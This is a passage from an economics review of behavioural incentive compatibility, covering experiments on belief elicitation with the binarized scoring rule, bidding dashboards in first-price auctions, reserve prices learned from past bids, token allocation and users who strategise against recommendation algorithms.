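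Danz and colleagues take this as further evidence of a pull towards the centre, but their breakdown of the errors fits that reading poorly. In the last two rounds, when the known chance was not 50 per cent, only 8.7 per cent of reports moved towards the centre, while 27.5 per cent moved towards the nearer extreme. Perhaps these students were reacting to recent results. If the red urn has an 80 per cent chance, it usually comes up, and a student who reported 0.8 sees that she earned a 96 per cent chance of winning. If she tries 0.9 next time, she will probably see 99 per cent. Results mislead overbidders in second-price auctions in a similar way. Two rounds with 60 people give few reports, so the pattern may not be reliable, but it suggests that feedback and payment figures can mislead people in different ways.

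### Testing the incentives by themselves

Students who misreport might be confused by the question rather than drawn by the payments. To separate these explanations, the researchers asked 162 people to choose among 11 pairs of lottery tickets instead of stating a belief. The pairs had the same chances of winning that the rule gives for reports of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue one, and people knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20 or 30 per cent. The researchers did not tell them which pair was best.

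Most people did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the red ticket had a 20 per cent chance of counting, 50.6 per cent chose a more even pair and 19.8 per cent a more lopsided one. At 30 per cent, the figures were 38.3 and 18.5 per cent. So the payments alone are enough to draw people towards the centre.

Danz and colleagues argue that a rule should be incentive compatible in behaviour as well as in theory, and they propose two minimum conditions for this "behavioural incentive compatibility". First, telling people about the incentives should make them more truthful. Second, when people choose directly among the incentives, most should pick the option that the theory assumes is best for them. The binarized rule fails both conditions. Li's obvious strategy-proofness also accounts for people's limits, but a theorist can check it by examining the mechanism, whereas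 testing these conditions requires an experiment.

The conditions are weak, as Danz and colleagues say, and a rule could meet both while many people still misreported. A rule that works well could also fail the first condition, because if a bare assurance already made everyone truthful, further information could not improve on it. That objection does not apply to the binarized rule, because information made its results worse. The uninformed students' better answers are also little evidence for the rule, because they did not know the payments and so its details cannot have motivated them.

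The older quadratic rule fails the first condition too. In an online test with 60 people in each group, 39.2 per cent of reports away from the centre were false when people had payment information, compared with 25.6 per cent when they did not.

In their 2024 review, Danz and colleagues apply the same approach to mechanism design more generally, since auctions, matching procedures and voting systems all depend on people seeing that truth serves their interests. The data in Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's *Data and Code* (2024) for the review come from four experiments on reported beliefs, so they do not show how auctions would do. (The term has a second meaning. Rees-Jones (2024), in the same issue of the journal, uses it for the assumption that people pursue their incentives apart from whatever mistakes the researcher has modelled.)

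The Osaka hint quiz comes close to testing the first condition for an auction, and its payoff information nearly doubled truthful bidding. The difference between the two rules probably explains much of the difference from the Pittsburgh result. In every case on the quiz, no bids earned more than the truthful ones, whereas Pittsburgh students who looked at the payments case by case saw an apparent advantage in moving away from the truth. The quiz also drew attention to the best answer, which the Pittsburgh slider did not. Payoff displays may also help in first-price auctions, but the best bid there is not the truthful one.

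### What a biased report does to research

A pull towards the centre matters most when researchers compare groups whose beliefs differ. In 2007, Niederle and Vesterlund found that men entered competitions more often than women of equal ability, partly because men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated that study with 142 students, who added numbers under a time limit and then stated how likely they were to have come first in a group of four.

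Without payment figures, men put their chances 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance. With payment figures, the gap was 4 points and indistinguishable from zero. Men's beliefs had been further from the centre, so the pull toward it affected them more. A researcher who had used only the version with payment figures would have concluded that confidence had nothing to do with the gender difference in who competes.

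The example is weak evidence, because a clear gap in one group and an unclear one in the other do not prove that the gaps differ. The measured difference is 11 points, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the uncertainty at about 8 points, so it could be chance. The risk is still real, since about 70 per cent of the earlier studies that Danz and colleagues reviewed had given participants figures about the payments.

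### Later studies

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. This makes a mistake in the original analysis unlikely, but cannot show whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, tried to test this by asking people at a conference about the odds in the British national lottery, but he got only 8 of the 140 participants he had planned for, too few to settle the question.

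*Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) used a different payment rule, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism (BDM), in which the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than the probability you reported, you get a bet that pays a prize if the event happens. If it is higher, you win the prize with a probability equal to that number. Suppose you believe the event has a 0.3 chance of happening. Reporting 0.3 gives you the bet on the event whenever the number is below 0.3 and better odds whenever it is above. Truthful reporting is therefore best whatever number the computer draws, just as truthful bidding in a second-price auction is best whatever your rivals bid.

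Sun told 99 people online that reporting truthfully was in their interest and explained the payments to about half of them. People who then failed at least one of four questions about the payments misreported about 23 percentage points more often than people who had received no explanation. Those who answered all four correctly misreported only about 1 point more often, which could easily be chance. The people who failed might have been careless and misreported under any instructions. But if carelessness were the only cause, those who answered all four correctly should have misreported less often than the group without an explanation, which would have included both careful and careless people, and they did not.

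With BDM, the harm seems to come from confusion, and a clearer explanation might remove it. With the binarized rule, people can understand the payments correctly and still be led to misreport their beliefs. More recent work fits this distinction. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared both rules with simply asking people, without paying for accuracy, and found that the two rules took considerably more mental effort. According to their research centre's summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people who were good with numbers did better under BDM, but the binarized rule did poorly at every level of numeracy. Simply asking worked about as well as either rule, or better.

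### Whether to withhold the payment details

The students gave the best answers when they knew nothing about how their reports affected their pay. Danz and colleagues admit that recommending withholding this information is "jarring", since researchers offer incentives so that people will respond to them. Withholding it did little harm in their experiment, where the stakes were a few dollars and students could ask for the exact rule afterwards, which one of the 60 did.

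The assurance that truth is best was correct for anyone who wanted the highest overall chance of winning, but it is harder to defend for someone who would rather have similar chances under either outcome. If the people who chose the more even tickets had misjudged the odds, the assurance would protect them from that mistake. If they understood the odds and preferred the even tickets, the researcher would be getting truthful reports by hiding an option they would have chosen. The calculator reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, so both misjudgment and preference could have played a part.

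The case for withholding the payment details is weaker outside a laboratory. If a company paid its sales staff for forecasts and told them only that honest forecasts would earn them the most, the staff would have more at stake than the students. They would also have to trust an employer with its own interest in the outcome, and that trust can be misplaced. Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, let participants play the seller and keep the revenue. When sellers were able to break the rules, they often overcharged the winner. Most bids in those auctions lay between the levels that theory predicts for a first-price auction and for an honest second-price one, so bidders seem to have protected themselves somewhat. An organiser who hides the payments makes it harder for people to tell whether they need such protection.

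Secrecy would also be hard to maintain, because regular participants see what they earn. Within four rounds, the students who got feedback became as untruthful as those who had known the payments from the start.

An organiser also can't count on people to report accurately just because they are told that truthful reporting is in their interest. Many applicants in the Israeli psychology match were told this and still ranked untruthfully. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* describes experimenters who were so confident in BDM that they told sellers it was in their interest to state their true minimum price. The prices that sellers named still tended to depend on the highest price the computer could draw, which should have been irrelevant. There is even less evidence for mechanisms that deal with questions whose answers nobody can check.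 Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 of these mechanisms and found only limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful.

A verbal description avoids most of the ethical problem. Danz and colleagues told one group that the computer would draw two random numbers. A student won if the event happened and her report was above the smaller number, or if it did not happen and her report was below the larger one. That is the complete rule, and a student who knew some mathematics could have worked out every chance of winning from it. This group misreported 24.5 per cent of the time, not significantly more than the students who had only the assurance. Danz and colleagues doubt that many of the group understood the incentives, but the experimenters had hidden nothing from them. It seems acceptable for an organiser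 to lead with such a description, or with the statement that truthful reporting is safe where that holds, as long as anyone who asks for the figures before reporting can have them.

Researchers can often ask a simpler question. Danz and colleagues suggest asking which outcome is most likely and paying a prize if the answer is right, or asking only whether a probability is above some level that matters for the study. The answers are less precise, but people can easily see why honesty is in their interest. When a researcher needs an exact probability, a rising clock may help, as it does in auctions. In one version of BDM, the participant bids against a robot that drops out at a random number, and the number at which she drops out is her report. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, found that the clock gave more accurate beliefs than direct reports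 when enough of the participants were naive. Part of the advantage arose because the clock sometimes stops before a naive participant has given her answer, which leaves that answer out of the data.

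## Payoff charts for bidders in first-price auctions

In a first-price auction, unlike a second-price one, a bidder can profit only by bidding below her value, and how far below she should bid depends on what her rivals are likely to bid. The number of truthful bids is therefore a poor measure of how well people do. A better measure is how close they come to the best response, the bid with the highest expected gain against their rivals.

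The same holds in a reverse auction, where sellers compete for a buyer and the seller with the lowest ask wins and receives that amount. Suppose a seller's cost is 40. If she asks 50, she has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and her expected gain is 0.6 × 10, or 6. If she asks 60, her chance falls to 40 per cent, but her expected gain rises to 0.4 × 20, or 8. If she truthfully asks 40, she wins more often but gains nothing.

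People find bidding in a first-price auction harder than bidding in a second-price auction. Shah and colleagues estimate from Kagel and Levin's published summary figures that first-price bids missed the theoretical bid by 24.8 per cent of its average, compared with 5.6 per cent for second-price bids. Some of that gap may be caution rather than error, because the theoretical first-price bid assumes that bidders are risk-neutral.

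To find the best bid unaided, a bidder has to guess her rivals' values, predict their bids, estimate her chance of winning at each price, and weigh that chance against the profit. A bidding dashboard forecasts the result of each possible bid, so she only has to do the last step. Google shows advertisers how many clicks to expect at each bid and what each click will cost. Booking.com shows hotels how many extra clicks a higher commission should bring.

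### Working back from the bid to the cost

In *Dashboard Mechanisms for Online Marketplaces*, Hartline, Johnsen and colleagues (2019) designed a mechanism around such charts. The operator gives each bidder a chart showing her chance of winning at every bid. After she bids, the operator infers the value or cost that would make her bid the best response to the chart, and picks the winners using these inferred figures. The winners still pay or receive their own bids. If everyone responds to the charts as well as possible, the same people win as if everyone had reported their true values or costs.

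In the seller's example, suppose her chance of winning falls by two percentage points for each extra 1 she asks.

| Ask | Chance of winning | Expected gain if her cost is 40 | Cost for which this ask is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 60% | 6 | 20 |
| 60 | 40% | 8 | 40 |
| 70 | 20% | 6 | 60 |

The last column comes from a formula that works for any smooth chart:

cost = ask − (chance of winning ÷ rate at which the chance falls as the ask rises)

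For an ask of 60, this gives 60 − 0.4/0.02 = 40. A buyer's value is the bid plus the corresponding ratio. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two buyers have chances of winning proportional to their bids. If one bids 1 and the other bids 2, the first has a one-in-three chance, and her bid is optimal only if she values the item at 2.5.

The operator can build the charts from earlier rounds by calculating how each possible bid would have done against the other bidders' inferred values. Hartline and colleagues proved that if values stay the same and everyone has followed the earlier charts, no bidder gains by departing from the next one. But if other bidders ignore their charts, following yours may be a bad strategy.

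In the stronger version, the operator keeps an account for each bidder of the difference between what she paid and what a truthful auction would have charged, then adjusts her later charts to recover or refund it. In an auction where everyone pays their bid, win or lose, the average difference per round is at most the highest inferred value divided by the number of rounds. Over 100 rounds with values of up to 50, that is at most 0.5.

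Even with these accounts, the result of a round could differ greatly from the published forecast. *Welfare-maximizing Guaranteed Dashboard Mechanisms* (Hartline, 2021) argues that bidders will not trust charts that can be wrong in this way, whatever their theoretical guarantees, and develops mechanisms that always deliver the published outcome. These mechanisms lose some efficiency, and the limits on that loss depend on how much bidders' values change between rounds. A bidder who trusts her chart still has to find the best bid on it.

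### Three charts of the same auction

Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline (2025), in *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms*, tested whether people can do this. They recruited 704 people online, gave each a cost of 85 coins, and had them sell in 20 rounds of a reverse first-price auction. Each person's only rival was a computer that drew its ask at random from a bell-shaped distribution. The researchers varied this distribution, which changed the best ask, and the charts were always accurate.

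Each person used one of three charts after a short tutorial and four practice tasks. None marked the best asking price for a cost of 85.

| Chart | What it showed | What the seller still had to do | Share of the best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | Chance of selling at each ask | Multiply each chance by the profit and compare | Significantly lower than with the other two |
| Payoff curves | Expected gain at each ask for costs of 50, 75 and 100 | Pick an ask between the peaks for 75 and 100 | 62% |
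| Payoff grid | Expected gain, shown by colour, for 11 costs and 11 asks | Pick an ask between the best ones for 80 and 90 | About 64% |

The seller with a cost of 40 who asks 50 would score 75 per cent on this measure (6 out of 8), so the average participant did worse than her. The scores also leave out asks that would have lost money, which were about a tenth of all asks. The small difference between the curves and the grid could be due to chance. Participants did worst with the win-probability chart, which is the most similar to the charts companies use.

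An earlier experiment also suggests that showing bidders their win probabilities alone does not help much. In *Does displaying probabilities affect bidding in first-price auctions?*, Ratan (2015) showed some bidders their chances of winning and found no significant difference in their bids. He did not reveal the results of past auctions, which may be why his finding differs from earlier evidence that such displays could reduce overbidding.

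Kayongo and colleagues also varied the feedback. In one block of ten rounds, participants learned whether they had sold and what they had earned. In the other, they also saw the cost the operator would infer from their ask. An inferred cost below 85 meant they had asked too little. This extra information made no significant difference, perhaps because the charts already contained it. The statistical model allowed for learning from round to round, but the researchers report no improvement with practice.

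### Why people asked too little

In about 80 per cent of rounds, participants asked for less than the best ask. Their asks stayed near their cost and changed little when the chart changed. A seller who knew the general mix of opponents but never saw a chart could have earned more than the average participant did with any of the three charts by repeating one sensible ask in every round. The payoff charts may have led people to ask for a little more in general without helping them adapt to each opponent.

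Some participants wrote that they had asked for less to improve their chance of winning. A few who used the payoff charts identified the ask with the highest expected profit but chose a lower one. This can be reasonable for a seller who dislikes risk. Suppose the seller with a cost of 40 values a gain by its square root. Asking 50 is then worth 0.6 × √10, or 1.90, to her, and asking 60 is worth 0.4 × √20, or 1.79, so 50 is the better ask for her. Economists often estimate about this much risk aversion from auction experiments.

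Misjudging the odds of winning and being averse to risk can lead to similar bids. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022) found a way to separate the two in *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions*. They had 208 people bid to buy an item against a computer whose bid was equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and a ceiling. The ceiling was 300 in one set of auctions and 400 or 500 in another. It should not affect the bids of someone who is risk-neutral and judges the odds correctly, because she never wants to bid above 300.

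A cautious bidder with a high value would bid above 300 when the ceiling is high, but stop at 300 when it is low, because that bid is certain to win. Someone who overrates small chances and underrates large ones would, at some values, bid less when the ceiling is high than when it is low. Each person made six pairs of bids. Allowing up to two exceptions per person, 43 people fitted the first pattern and 65 the second, with 21 counted in both. Another 19 bid the same under both ceilings, and the remaining 102 fitted none of these patterns.

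Many of those 102 seem to have bid less simply because the ceiling was lower. Haruvy and colleagues suggest that the ceiling may have served as an anchor, much as the prediction forms did in the East Anglia lottery markets. If so, the range of prices on a chart's axis might also influence bids.

### Training without the risk of losing

Kayongo and colleagues ran a second experiment with 240 people to test whether participants had trouble reading the charts or just wanted to win. In the first ten rounds, payoffs did not depend on chance, so people could check that the chart was right. Some saw a curve for their own cost of 85, some saw the curves for costs of 50, 75 and 100, and some saw first one and then the other. In the last ten rounds, payoffs depended on chance again, and everyone used the curves for other costs.

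| Training | Share of best gain in training | Share once chance returned |
|---|---|---|
| Own-cost curve | 69% | 60% |
| Own-cost curve, then curves for other costs | 56%, then 71% | 60% |
| Curves for other costs | 58% | 56% |
| None (first experiment) | – | 62% |

No group ended up better than the untrained people in the first experiment. Kayongo and colleagues take this as a sign that people prefer certain wins, because training should have had a lasting effect if the charts had merely been hard to read. The second row is the best evidence for their view, since those participants' score fell from 71 to 60 per cent when chance returned, even though they used the same kind of chart throughout.

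A preference for safe wins explains the other rows less well. People who trained only with the curves for other costs did about as badly without chance as with it. The first group lost their own-cost curve at the same time that chance returned, so either change could have lowered their score. Even when they had that curve, faced no risk and only had to choose its highest point, they gave up almost a third of the possible gain. A preference for safe wins can't explain that loss, but inattention or a misunderstanding of the auction could. In a shorter version of the paper, Kayongo and colleagues are more cautious and mention limited attention and difficulty applying the training as alternatives to risk preferences.

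The participants were new to auctions and played for small bonuses. The researchers had set these so that perfect use of the chart would pay 35 per cent more than ignoring it. An advertiser who spends thousands a day has more reason to study a chart, and may do better than the participants even with the win-probability version.

### When the operator infers the wrong cost

A low ask is a problem for the operator whether it comes from caution or confusion. If a seller with a cost of 40 asks 50, the operator infers a cost of 20. If another seller with a cost of 30 sees the same chart and makes the best ask, 55, the operator correctly infers 30 but buys from the first seller, whose cost is actually higher. The lowest-cost seller would still win if every inferred cost were too low by the same amount, but people differ in how they respond to charts.

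In the first experiment, the costs inferred by assuming perfect responses varied widely and were mostly well below 85. Kayongo and colleagues then tried a quantal response model, in which people choose better asks more often than worse ones but not every time. The probability of each ask is proportional to e^(λ × expected gain), where λ measures precision. With λ at 0.5, the seller in the example is about 2.7 times as likely to ask 60 as 50. This model made the estimates less scattered, but they were still too low. Adding risk aversion cut the average squared error to roughly a tenth of its level under perfect responses, although the estimates remained somewhat low.

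Kayongo and colleagues don't claim that this is how people think, and recommend it only because it gives better estimates. But every participant had the same cost, so the experiment can't show whether the improved estimates would rank sellers with different costs correctly, which an operator needs to do to pick a winner. Since people hardly reacted to the charts, the researchers also suggest trying a simpler model in which everyone adds a fixed margin to their cost.

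Bidders may also react to the previous round. Neugebauer and Selten (2002), in *Individual Behavior of First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, had people bid against computers in 100 auctions with the same value throughout, and varied the feedback after each one. Past results influenced the next bid, and showing people only the winning bid could be enough to produce overbidding. With only that feedback, losers can see when a higher bid would have earned them a profit, and they bid more, but winners don't learn how much less they could have paid. According to Ockenfels and Selten's *Impulse Balance Equilibrium and Feedback in First Price Auctions*, sellers earn less when bidders also see the losing bids.

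Suppose the seller with a cost of 40 correctly asks 60, loses to an ask of 55, and asks 54 in the next round. If the chart is unchanged, the operator will infer that her cost has fallen from 40 to 28. She may have just reacted to the loss, with no plan to get better terms later by bidding low, but the operator sees only the lower ask.

Such errors also affect other people, because the operator builds new charts from inferred costs. A seller who always appears to have a cost of 20 keeps winning sales that should go to others, though her rivals' charts stay accurate because the operator treats 20 as her cost. If her inferred cost moves up and down with her latest result, her rivals' charts become unreliable as well. Zhang, Hartline and Hullman (2023), in *Designing Shared Information Displays for Agents of Varying Strategic Sophistication*, observe that forecasts often look inaccurate in hindsight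 because people responded to them. The payment accounts can't correct for a misread chart, because the operator uses the same inferred costs to calculate what each bidder should have paid.

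## Systems that learn from past reports

The seller in the last example lowered her ask because she had just lost, without thinking about later rounds. If she had known that the operator was learning from her asks, she might have changed them on purpose. When reports in one round affect later rounds in this way, misreporting can be a sound strategy.

### A minimum price learned from the buyer's own bid

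Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 in each of two second-price rounds, and her only rival always bids 2. In the second round, the seller sets a minimum price of 80 per cent of the buyer's first bid. The second round is the last, so she should bid 10 there. Her total gain depends on her first bid.

| First bid | Gain in round 1 | Minimum price in round 2 | Gain in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
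| 10 (truthful) | 8 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

All three bids win the first round at a price of 2, so the whole difference comes from the minimum price. For first bids between 2.5 and 10, her total is 18 − 0.8 × the first bid. Lowering the first bid below 2.5 gains her nothing more, because the rival's bid of 2 then sets the price.

A real buyer would not know the rival's bid, and a low bid might lose. Suppose the rival's bid in each round is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. If the buyer first bids *b*, her expected total is 5 + *b* − 0.082*b*², which is highest when *b* is about 6.1. That bid earns her 8.05 on average, compared with 6.8 for a truthful one. She loses some first rounds she would have won at a profit, but she gains more from the lower minimum than she gives up in those rounds.

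The seller may gain nothing from learning. If the buyer bids 2.5 in the original example, the seller receives 2 in each round, the same as with no minimum price. *Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions* (2018) proves a similar result for bidders who are all alike and a seller who treats their past bids as their true values. Hummel (2018), in *Reserve Prices in Repeated Auctions*, finds that bidders who know more than the seller about how values are distributed will always bid as if their values were lower than they are. This can hurt the seller so much that she would do better to commit to the minimum price that suits the lowest values she thinks possible.

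### When truthful bidding stays best

Truthful bidding stays best when a bidder's bid cannot affect later prices. *Bring Your Own Objective* (Narang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a computer network in which programs bid for the right to send data. Because a bidder who loses one round may still win a later one, the paper uses "truthful" in a wider sense, to mean bidding how much more winning now is worth than losing. Suppose a buyer needs only one item, values it at 10, and expects to gain 4 on average if she has to wait. Her truthful bid is 10 minus 4, or 6.

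The condition holds for a bidder who will never return, and approximately for one bidder among thousands. It fails when a bidder can change who is still competing. Narang and colleagues give the example of a program with no urgent need that bids high early to try to make rivals miss their deadlines and drop out, which would lower later prices. Their system shows bidders only a broad summary of past prices and charges them at the end, which makes the link between bids and later prices harder to exploit but doesn't remove it.

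An organiser can do better by basing each bidder's minimum price only on other people's bids. In the two-round example, the minimum price would be 80 per cent of the rival's bid, or 1.6, so the buyer gains 16 with any first bid above 2, including a truthful bid of 10. This works well only if there are enough similar bidders for their bids to be informative. It also does not stop rivals from changing their bids in response to the buyer's.

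*Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2014) describes rougher versions of this remedy from online advertising, where sellers widely used past bids to set minimum prices. In a large field experiment at Yahoo!, researchers left out the highest bid in each auction when they estimated what advertisers were willing to pay, but a losing bid could still affect later minimums. Another common proposal is to pool data from different kinds of advertisement so that no single advertiser has much influence, but the resulting minimum may not suit any one kind well.

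The simplest remedy is to fix the minimum price in advance and keep to it. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that this costs the seller nothing if she already knows how bidders' values are distributed and the distribution meets a standard condition. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, for example, the best minimum is 5 in every round, whatever people have bid.

Learning from past bids can raise revenue when the seller doesn't know whether bidders place a high or low value on what she is selling. For this case, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh propose a minimum price that rises once, permanently, after any bid exceeds a set threshold. A bidder gains little by bidding low to prevent the rise if a competitor will probably trigger it anyway, so truthful bidding is close to the best strategy. In their numerical examples, revenue was up to 23 per cent higher than with the best fixed minimum.

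### Buyers who turn down good offers

The closest laboratory evidence on how people respond to learned minimum prices comes from posted prices, which are in effect minimum prices with no rival bidders. In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat (2024) offered 1,207 people online a $10 Walmart gift card in up to four rounds. The price started at $7, rose by $1 after each purchase and fell by $1 after each refusal. Everyone knew that an algorithm set the prices, but most groups did not learn what it based them on.

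Someone who values the card at $8 gains $1 by buying it at $7. The next price is then $8, so she gains nothing more. If she refuses the first offer, the next price is $6 and she gains $2.

Participants didn't know which round would be their last until they reached it. This let Porat compare people in their last round, who had no reason to hold back, with people at the same stage who expected more rounds. The table shows the share who bought the card.

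| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 34% (last) | – | – | – |
| Two rounds | 32% | 45% (last) | – | – |
| Three rounds | 34% | 31% | 52% (last) | – |
| Four rounds | 27% | 27% | 45% | 43% (last) |
| Four rounds, told that purchases could affect prices | 32% | 25% | 41% | 50% (last) |

In the first round, expecting to play again made no clear difference to whether people bought the card. By the second round, after a single price change, people who expected more rounds bought it much less often than those who knew they were in their last. The gap in the third round was smaller and could be due to chance. Some people seem to have quickly learned to refuse an offer to get a lower price later. The groups valued the card similarly afterwards, so an unintended change in how much people valued it probably does not explain the refusals.

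Porat also concludes that telling people about the link made them hold back more. But he compared the informed group with uninformed people in their last round, which mixes the effect of the information with the effect of expecting to play again. It is fairer to compare the two four-round groups. In the second round, 25 per cent of the informed group and 27 per cent of the uninformed group bought the card; in the third, 41 and 45 per cent did. With just over 170 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The uninformed group may have learned most of what was in the notice by seeing the price change once.

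In the second round, 55 per cent of informed participants refused offers at or below the value they later put on the card, compared with 24 per cent of uninformed participants in their last round. This result is more striking but has the same problem, so we can't tell from these two figures how much of the difference came from the notice.

Two further groups could stop the algorithm from using a decision. Sharing a purchase would raise the price and sharing a refusal would lower it, so they could gain by hiding purchases and sharing refusals. Comparing each person's own decisions across the second and third rounds, Porat found that people were about 14 percentage points less likely to share a purchase than a refusal. They still shared about four-fifths of their decisions overall, and many let the price rise when they could have kept it level at no cost.

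People may find it harder to hide a high valuation when they face a human seller. *Dynamic Pricing in Bilateral Relationships* (Buehler, Epper and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in St. Gallen in which sellers rented a fictitious good to buyers over ten periods. Each buyer valued the good at either 50 or 100 throughout, and the seller knew only that there was a 60 per cent chance that the value was 100. A high-value buyer who accepts a price above 50 reveals her value, and the seller can then charge her close to 100 for the remaining periods. Only 39 per cent of high-value buyers refused such offers for strategic reasons, although 90 per cent of sellers raised their prices after an acceptance.

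Buyers were more patient when the good was for sale outright, and 72 per cent of high-value buyers held out for a lower price. Perhaps it is easier to wait for one price to fall than to foresee how accepting today will affect a series of later prices.

Sellers in the rental experiment earned less on average when they could learn and adjust their prices as they went along (337) than when they had to fix all ten prices in advance (385). This fits the theoretical case for committing to a price, although in other respects these sellers did not set prices as the theory predicts.

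### Tokens that carry over between rounds

Links between rounds can also encourage honesty. Suppose commuters share a priority lane and an organiser asks them each day how urgent their journey is. If claiming urgency has no consequences for them, everyone will claim it. Requiring commuters to bid tokens from a limited supply means that a high bid today leaves them with fewer for tomorrow, so they have a reason to save their tokens for the days that matter most.

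American food banks already use a system like this. They bid "shares" for donated food, the highest bidders pay what they bid, and the organisers redistribute the payments at the end of each day. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested the idea on 400 people recruited online, who played 50 rounds in groups of 20 and started with nine tokens each.

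In each round, the software paired people at random and privately showed each of them how many points they would earn by winning. An ordinary round was worth 1 point. In some groups, half of the rounds were urgent and worth 5 points, and in the others, a quarter were urgent and worth 9. The higher bidder took the points and paid their bid, and the software divided the payments among the group.

Always giving the win to the person with the greater need, instead of tossing a coin, would increase the points per pair by a third when urgent rounds are worth 5 points, and by half in the other version. At least one person in a pair has an urgent round three-quarters of the time, so when urgent rounds are worth 5 points, this rule would produce 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1, or 4 points per pair, compared with 3 from tossing a coin.

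The typical group gained about 5 per cent in the first version and 9 per cent in the second. The main error was bidding too much in ordinary rounds, as if tokens would be of little use later. The best tenth of participants bid roughly as theory recommends, while the worst tenth, which included most of those who had dropped out, bid about the same whether or not a round was urgent. Even so, when Elokda and colleagues ranked participants by performance, every tenth except the lowest did better than the corresponding tenth under random allocation.

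Participants did not clearly improve with practice. The median participant did 11.1 per cent better than random allocation in the first half of the experiment and 12.0 per cent better in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants saw the opposing bid after every round, but they could not learn from it what a token would be worth to them ten rounds later.

Participants did better in an earlier token experiment by Engelmann and Grimm (2012), which Elokda and colleagues describe. They received 20 tokens of fixed value for 40 periods, each with an even chance of being urgent, and achieved close to the best possible result. They only had to decide whether to spend a token, but the simplicity of that choice may not explain their success. Elokda and colleagues restricted half of their own groups to bidding nothing or half of their tokens, and these groups did no better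 overall than those who could bid any amount. The budget may have helped more, because people with 20 tokens for 40 periods could work out how often to spend one. An organiser can offer that help only if she knows how often people's needs are urgent.

### Steering later recommendations

Evidence from outside auctions suggests that many people think ahead about how a system will use their behaviour. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a user and a platform that interact repeatedly. The platform suggests something, such as a video, and the user responds. The platform then updates its estimate of how she behaves and uses it to choose the next suggestion. A "naive" user responds as if the platform were not learning from her, while a "strategic" user also considers what the platform will suggest later.

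Suppose a user would get 1 unit of enjoyment from a celebrity gossip video, but watching it would lead the platform to show her ten more in place of videos she likes better. If she enjoys each of the ten 0.2 units less than the video it replaces, she loses 2 units in total, so she is better off skipping the first video. In a related laboratory experiment cited by Cen and colleagues, more than half of users consciously adjusted their behaviour on online platforms in this way. In the experiment, the model also helped to predict when people would do so.

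Skipping the video may suit both sides for now, because the user gets a varied feed and keeps using the platform. Cen and colleagues show that such behaviour can help a platform whose interests are close enough to the user's. But the same data can mislead the platform when it uses them for something else. If it introduces a feed with a strict limit on gossip, the user can safely watch the occasional gossip video, but her past skips make it look as if she dislikes them.

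Collecting a different signal may not solve the problem. If the platform starts measuring how long people pause on each post, users who find out may change how they scroll. Cen and colleagues also doubt that delaying the use of new data would help much, because users tend to think about how a platform will use their behaviour and little about when. They recommend designing the algorithm so that users have no reason to act strategically and can expect at least a minimum benefit. Offering a choice of algorithms or a direct way to give feedback could help, because a user who can ask for less gossip doesn't have to pretend to dislike it.

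The model assumes that users know exactly how the platform's algorithm works. Real users have to guess, so they may skip videos to avoid consequences that would not have occurred.

### Explaining a rule that people can exploit

People can respond incorrectly to an algorithm even when they are told how it works. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) studies scoring rules that an organisation might use for admissions or loans. Such a rule multiplies an applicant's features by weights, adds up the results and accepts everyone whose total is above a threshold. Applicants can put effort into improving their features, either honestly, by studying for a test, or dishonestly, by cheating on it.

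In a user study, people who received an explanation of the rule tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one. These errors grew when the rule had more features or more unequal weights. When the weights were similar, some people put too much effort into a feature simply because it had started lower.

Suppose a rule gives a weight of 0.7 to a test and 0.3 to an essay. On either one, the first five points of improvement take an hour each and further points take two hours each. An applicant with ten hours should spend them all on the test, which improves her test result by 7.5 points and her overall score by 5.25. If she thinks the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, she will divide her time equally between the two and raise her overall score by only 5. She may then miss the threshold even though she read the explanation and acted on it.

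Such mistakes can leave the organisation worse off than if every applicant had gamed the rule perfectly. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that this can happen because qualified people may stop short of the threshold, while unqualified people do more than they need to and get in.

When a rule rewards misreporting, no explanation can make truthful reporting the best strategy, and a good explanation may show people how to gain by misreporting. In the two-round auction, a buyer who understands how the seller sets the minimum price will lower her first bid. Keeping the rule secret may not prevent this for long, since some of Porat's participants adjusted after one price change. An organiser gives returning bidders bad advice, even if she believes it, when she tells them to bid their values because each round is a second-price auction.

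Explanations can help more when the link between rounds rewards honesty. Someone who bids the same number of tokens in every round, urgent or not, would probably do better by saving tokens for urgent rounds, and telling her so should help the rest of the group too. Elokda and colleagues gave all participants the same general introduction to the system, so their experiment can't show how much such advice would improve people's bids.

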